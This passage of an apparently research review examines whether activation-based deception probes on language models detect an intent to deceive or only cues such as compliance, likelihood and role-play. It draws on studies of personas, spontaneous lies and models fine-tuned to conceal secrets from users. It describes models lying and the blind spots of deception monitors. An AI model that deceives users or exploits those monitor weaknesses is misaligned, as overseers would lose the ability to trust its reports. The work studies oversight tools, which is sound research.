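*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) studies role-play on a larger scale, using prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five are types of people who exist today, such as flat-earthers; five come from fiction, such as a Party member in Orwell's *1984*; and five come from history, such as a medieval physician. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. The first author checked that the assistant's answers were correct and that the persona's answers contradicted them.

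The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if the answer suits the persona. They do so because a false statement reaches the user whatever the model's reason for writing it. The label therefore records whether an answer contradicts the model's default belief, so a probe can match the labels perfectly without detecting any intention to deceive.

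In the original responses, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false answer follows a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this cue by placing both answers after the same persona prompt, as if the model had written them. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-pair probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

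The same probe scored 0.819 when both answers followed the assistant prompt. Since the prompt was again identical for both answers, the probe must also respond to something in the answers. It may partly detect whether an answer fits the prompt, since true answers fit the assistant prompt and false answers fit the persona prompt. The pattern is even clearer for a probe trained on the model's reply to "Did you lie?", which scored 0.991 under the assistant prompt and 0.328 under the persona prompt. The remaining comparison, between true answers after the persona prompt and false answers after the assistant prompt, would show how a probe ranks answers when the prompt and the answer's truth push its score in opposite directions.

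The fall to 0.438 is consistent with the claim that the probe reads intent. If a persona prompt gives the model an intention to mislead, that intention is present for both answers, so a probe for intent should be unable to separate them. The results of the tests that follow are harder to explain this way.

### Setting truth against three cues

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that earlier probes had learned properties that usually accompany true statements. For each of three such properties, they built a dataset in which the false answer has the property and the true answer lacks it.

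The likelihood test gives the model a long quiz in which false answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are false. By the last question, the model is almost certain to give another false answer. The persona belief test introduces Nora, a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The instruction compliance test asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. Other prompts ask for round brackets, so the type of bracket doesn't reveal the label.

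The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions.

| What the probe learned to separate | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (the instruction-pair probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The same contrast with "untruthful", without a trained classifier | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
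| Characters who tell the truth and who deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements without a chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
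| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The retrained probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe except one scored below chance on compliance. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but only 0.196 with the original prompts, so its scale seems to be reversed. Flipping the scale would give 0.044 on compliance and 0.804 with the original prompts, the same pattern as the other probes.

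A score as low as 0.032 shows that a probe consistently ranks the answers in the wrong order. Using the wrong brackets isn't dishonest, so these scores are hard to reconcile with a probe that reads only intent. They show that compliance outweighs truth when the two conflict, but not that the probes ignore truth. Adding "[13]", which is true and follows the rule, and "(11)", which is false and breaks it, to the dataset would show how much each factor contributes. Since "[13]" and "[11]" both follow the rule, comparing them would test the effect of truth alone.

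The training data may explain part of the result. In the instruction-pair design, a true fact that follows the "deceptive" prompt counts as deceptive, even though stating it disobeys the prompt. The probe could therefore learn to associate disobedience with deception. Cutting the last five tokens should weaken this link, because the sentence then stops before it becomes true.

Natarajan and colleagues describe a case in Gemma 2 9B that fits this account. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The instruction-pair probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

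The likelihood test also contains a cue, because each question comes with a line stating the correct answer. A probe could succeed by detecting that the reply contradicts the answer just before it, so a high score is weaker evidence that the probe tracks truth than it seems.

### What the retrained probe learned

Von Klinski and colleagues started from a probe trained on simple statements in a chat, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", together with false and negated versions. They added questions that the model cannot answer both honestly and obediently. The system prompt is an instruction to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks, for example, whether oxygen has the symbol O. The obedient answer, "No", counts as deceptive, and "Yes" counts as honest. Of the total probability the model assigned to "Yes" and "No", more than 99 per cent went to the obedient answer.

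A classifier that relied on compliance or likelihood would get these training examples wrong, so training pushes it to rely on truth instead. A probe with the original topics plus the added questions scored 0.975 under the shared persona prompt, up from 0.885, and its compliance score rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

The perfect scores on the three tests therefore mostly confirm that the training worked. Von Klinski and colleagues say the result shouldn't be surprising, because they built the training data to separate truth from these properties. The score of 0.976 on persona prompts is more informative, since no personas appeared in training. But a true answer after a persona prompt is also unlikely and disobedient, so this test repeats a conflict that the probe had learned to handle.

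Results on other models suggest that the list of cues is incomplete. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, where the retrained probe scored 0.988. In Gemma 3 27B, the retrained probe scored 0.900, lower than the 0.934 for a probe trained on a large set of truthful and dishonest replies. Its lowest score for any persona in that model was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter stories.

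The retrained probe also no longer targets intent, because it learned from answers that the researchers supplied, with labels that depend only on whether each answer is true. A fact-checker who saw only the question and the answer could assign the same labels. The probe might also use differences in style, since one of the assistant's answers includes the phrase "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" and the conspiracy theorist's begins with "It's obvious". Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline would show how much the activations add. The probe could still be useful for catching false statements, but its success isn't evidence that it has found a plan to deceive.

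### False statements that deceive nobody

Gupta and colleagues tested two of the original probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using responses that resemble deception but mislead nobody. One was the instruction-pair probe, and the other was trained on characters with a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. Every response counted as honest, so any flag was a false positive.

| Task | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
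|---|---|---|
| Complete a fact sarcastically | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Play a game of "Wrong Answers Only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Recite a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Complete a fact as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Complete a fact as an alien | Below 36% | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase a character's lie | Below 36% | Below 36% |
| Translate a character's lie into Spanish | Below 36% | Below 36% |

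Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play, factual errors or text connected with deception, and can't distinguish lying from acting in a play. They limit this conclusion to the probes and model they tested.

In the translation task, the prompt explicitly mentions deception and describes an employee who wants to convince a manager that they are ill, yet the probes usually stayed below their thresholds, so words about deception in the prompt aren't enough to trigger them. The recital task also contains a lie, but there the model speaks the line in the liar's own voice, which suggests that the probes respond to speaking as a deceiver. However, translation also changes the language, and some paraphrases open with an explanatory sentence that could lower the average score over tokens. The low rate for the alien may have a simpler cause, since the alien in the published example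 correctly names Russia as the largest country.

A model voicing a liar may represent the liar's intention to deceive, in which case the probe is detecting that intention correctly. The recital result is compatible with this explanation. But the intention would belong to the character, and a monitor that can't distinguish a character's intentions from the model's own would flag a lot of harmless fiction. The explanation is harder to defend for sarcasm and the game of wrong answers, because nobody in those exchanges is meant to believe the false statement.

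### What 70.6 per cent of the variance can show

Natarajan and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about what these probes detect. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts, the choice of tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in the probes' scores, the layer 2.7 per cent, the facts 2.5 per cent and the tokens 0.6 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent.

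They reason that changing the instruction from telling an outright lie to concealing something changes the kind of deceptive intent, whereas replacing facts about animals with facts about history changes only the content. Because the instructions matter much more than the topic, they conclude that the probes capture intent.

The share of variance comes from comparing the average score *m<sub>p</sub>* for each instruction pair *p* with the overall average *m*:

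share = Σ(*m<sub>p</sub>* − *m*)² / Σ(*a* − *m*)²

Here *a* is the score of a single probe, and both sums run over all the probes. Suppose one instruction pair gives scores of 0.81 and 0.79 with two sets of facts, and another gives 0.61 and 0.59. The top sum is 0.0400 and the bottom sum is 0.0404, so the instructions explain 99 per cent of the variance. The calculation would be the same whether the better pair evoked a stronger intention or was merely worded more like the test scenarios.

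The small effect of the facts isn't evidence that the probe reads intent either. Every fact appears after both the honest and the deceptive instruction, so the facts can't predict the label, whether the probe reads intent or wording. The share also depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31.

Their other results offer some support. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and forgery, and generated test responses for each type with different wording. The probe for the matching type ranked among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Probes trained on control instructions, such as telling a joke or playing a role, gave scores that formed a separate group from the deception probes' scores. So the deception probes have more in common than a difference between two prompts.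 But shared words about dishonesty could produce the same grouping, and the test responses also came from prompts that asked for the behaviour.

Researchers could separate the two readings by writing many instruction pairs for each type of deception, with as little shared wording as possible. They could then divide the 70.6 per cent into variance between types and variance between wordings of the same type. If the variance between wordings were large, the probes would depend heavily on phrasing, as Noël found for directions that were supposed to represent being tested.

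A large difference between types would still leave open whether the probes respond to the intention or to its usual subject matter. Crossed prompts could settle that:

| Prompt | Mentions deception | Reason to deceive | A probe for intent | A probe for wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to mislead a customer about a fault | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| A request to translate a liar's words | Yes | No | Low | High |
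| A sales bonus that depends on hiding a fault | No | Yes | High | Low |
| An ordinary question about the product | No | No | Low | Low |

The bonus prompt needs a further check, because a model given an incentive to deceive may not intend to. Researchers could keep only the scenarios in which the model hides the fault from a customer who doesn't know about it but mentions it to one who does. Before the model starts its answer, they could then swap activations along the probe's direction between the two versions of each scenario and see whether the swap changes what the model discloses.

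### Deception without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used scenarios like the bonus prompt. Each prompt to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct contained a fact and a question about it. One set of prompts also included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The other set included an incentive but no instruction, and another language model judged whether each response was deceptive.

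| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt only | Spontaneous, end of prompt only | 0.530 | 0.604 |

Guessing would give 0.5 on both measures. The probes transferred well between instructed and spontaneous deception in both directions, though better from spontaneous to instructed. They therefore can't be detecting only an instruction to lie.

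However, the tests on response tokens can't separate intent from content. The judge assigned the spontaneous labels by reading the response, and the activations on those tokens encode the same text. The probe could be detecting only that the response contradicts or omits the fact stated in the prompt. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the response, the probe barely beat guessing. If the model had already formed a plan to deceive, this probe couldn't detect it.

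Luikham also tested steering, using the difference between deceptive and honest activations at the end of the prompt, the position that worked best for changing behaviour. Subtracting the direction from instructed deception turned 96.6 per cent of the spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting the direction from spontaneous deception turned 86.2 per cent. Subtracting random directions did so for 35 per cent, so general disturbance explains some of the effect but not most of it. These percentages come from a small number of fabrications. The steering was also applied at every token, as in the tool-call experiments, so the effect may not come from changing an earlier decision.

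*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on prompted deception but between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous deception, which occurs without an added instruction. At the threshold used in practice, they flagged 9 per cent of spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2 per cent in the larger. The paper doesn't consider this strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the missed lies are subtle. Transfer may have worked better in Luikham's scenarios because they were built to produce clear incentives to deceive.

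### Test models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues removed the instruction differently, by training it into the model. They wrote a system prompt describing a secret the model should keep, such as a belief that the user is female, which it should deny having. They collected responses to that prompt, had another model edit them lightly, deleted the prompt and fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on the edited responses. The 13 resulting models conceal their secrets without any instruction in the prompt.

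A model trained to say something false may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the statement or just learned to repeat it. So Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for its effects on unrelated tasks. For example, one model uses the feminine "allée" when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French for the user. On such tasks, the newer Qwen version acted on its trained belief about the user's gender in 78 per cent of cases, and the older one in 60 per cent.

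The verification is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

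A language model that read the written reasoning reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them.

The instruction-pair probe lost less information than its fall to 0.52 suggests. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The missing instruction can't fully explain the fall, because the probe also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained model the original system prompt about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with that prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its own decline.

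These models would allow a test in which the probe can't use the text to distinguish a lie from an honest statement. The statement "I don't have any information about your gender" is a lie from a model with the gender secret but honest from one trained to underperform at maths. Researchers could give both models the same question and the same reply, then compare the probe's scores. Both models come from the same original model and went through the same kind of training, so a consistent difference across many such pairs would be hard to attribute to wording. It would be evidence that the probe detects a hidden belief, but showing that it detects an intention to mislead would require another test that changes what the user already knows.

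### Acting on weak evidence

Nobody has shown that a deception probe reads intent independently of its usual cues. Some people argue that developers and governments should act on evidence from these probes anyway, and Gupta and colleagues set out the case for doing so. If missing a dangerous model would be far worse than raising a false alarm, waiting for rigorous proof could be the greater mistake. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Risks such as scheming are especially easy to neglect because they are hard to measure.

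Gupta and colleagues accept much of this. They say behavioural evidence can already justify not only monitoring and further investigation but also outside evaluation and incident reporting, which don't require a settled account of why a model behaved as it did. They disagree about how researchers should describe the evidence. Presenting a weak result as a strong one can draw limited resources away from real vulnerabilities, and repeated overclaiming damages the credibility of safety research. They think precaution should guide what people do under uncertainty, but that researchers should still report the uncertainty rigorously.

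The reply works well for measures that take little effort. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive, and that a probe flags 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses and 1 per cent of honest ones. Of 100,000 responses, it would flag about 73 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so roughly 7 per cent of its flags would be correct. That may be enough to justify a second look at each flagged response, but not to conclude that a particular model is scheming. Cooney and colleagues similarly think that probes could plausibly serve as one auditing tool among several, even if they detect something that only correlates with lying, but that current methods can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

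The two sides could still disagree about costly measures, such as delaying a release. Gupta and colleagues say that the evidence required should depend on how much harm false alarms do compared with missed dangers, but they don't estimate either. A developer who worries most about missed deception should also put little weight on a negative result from a detector that, in one 70-billion-parameter model, flagged only 2 per cent of spontaneous lies.
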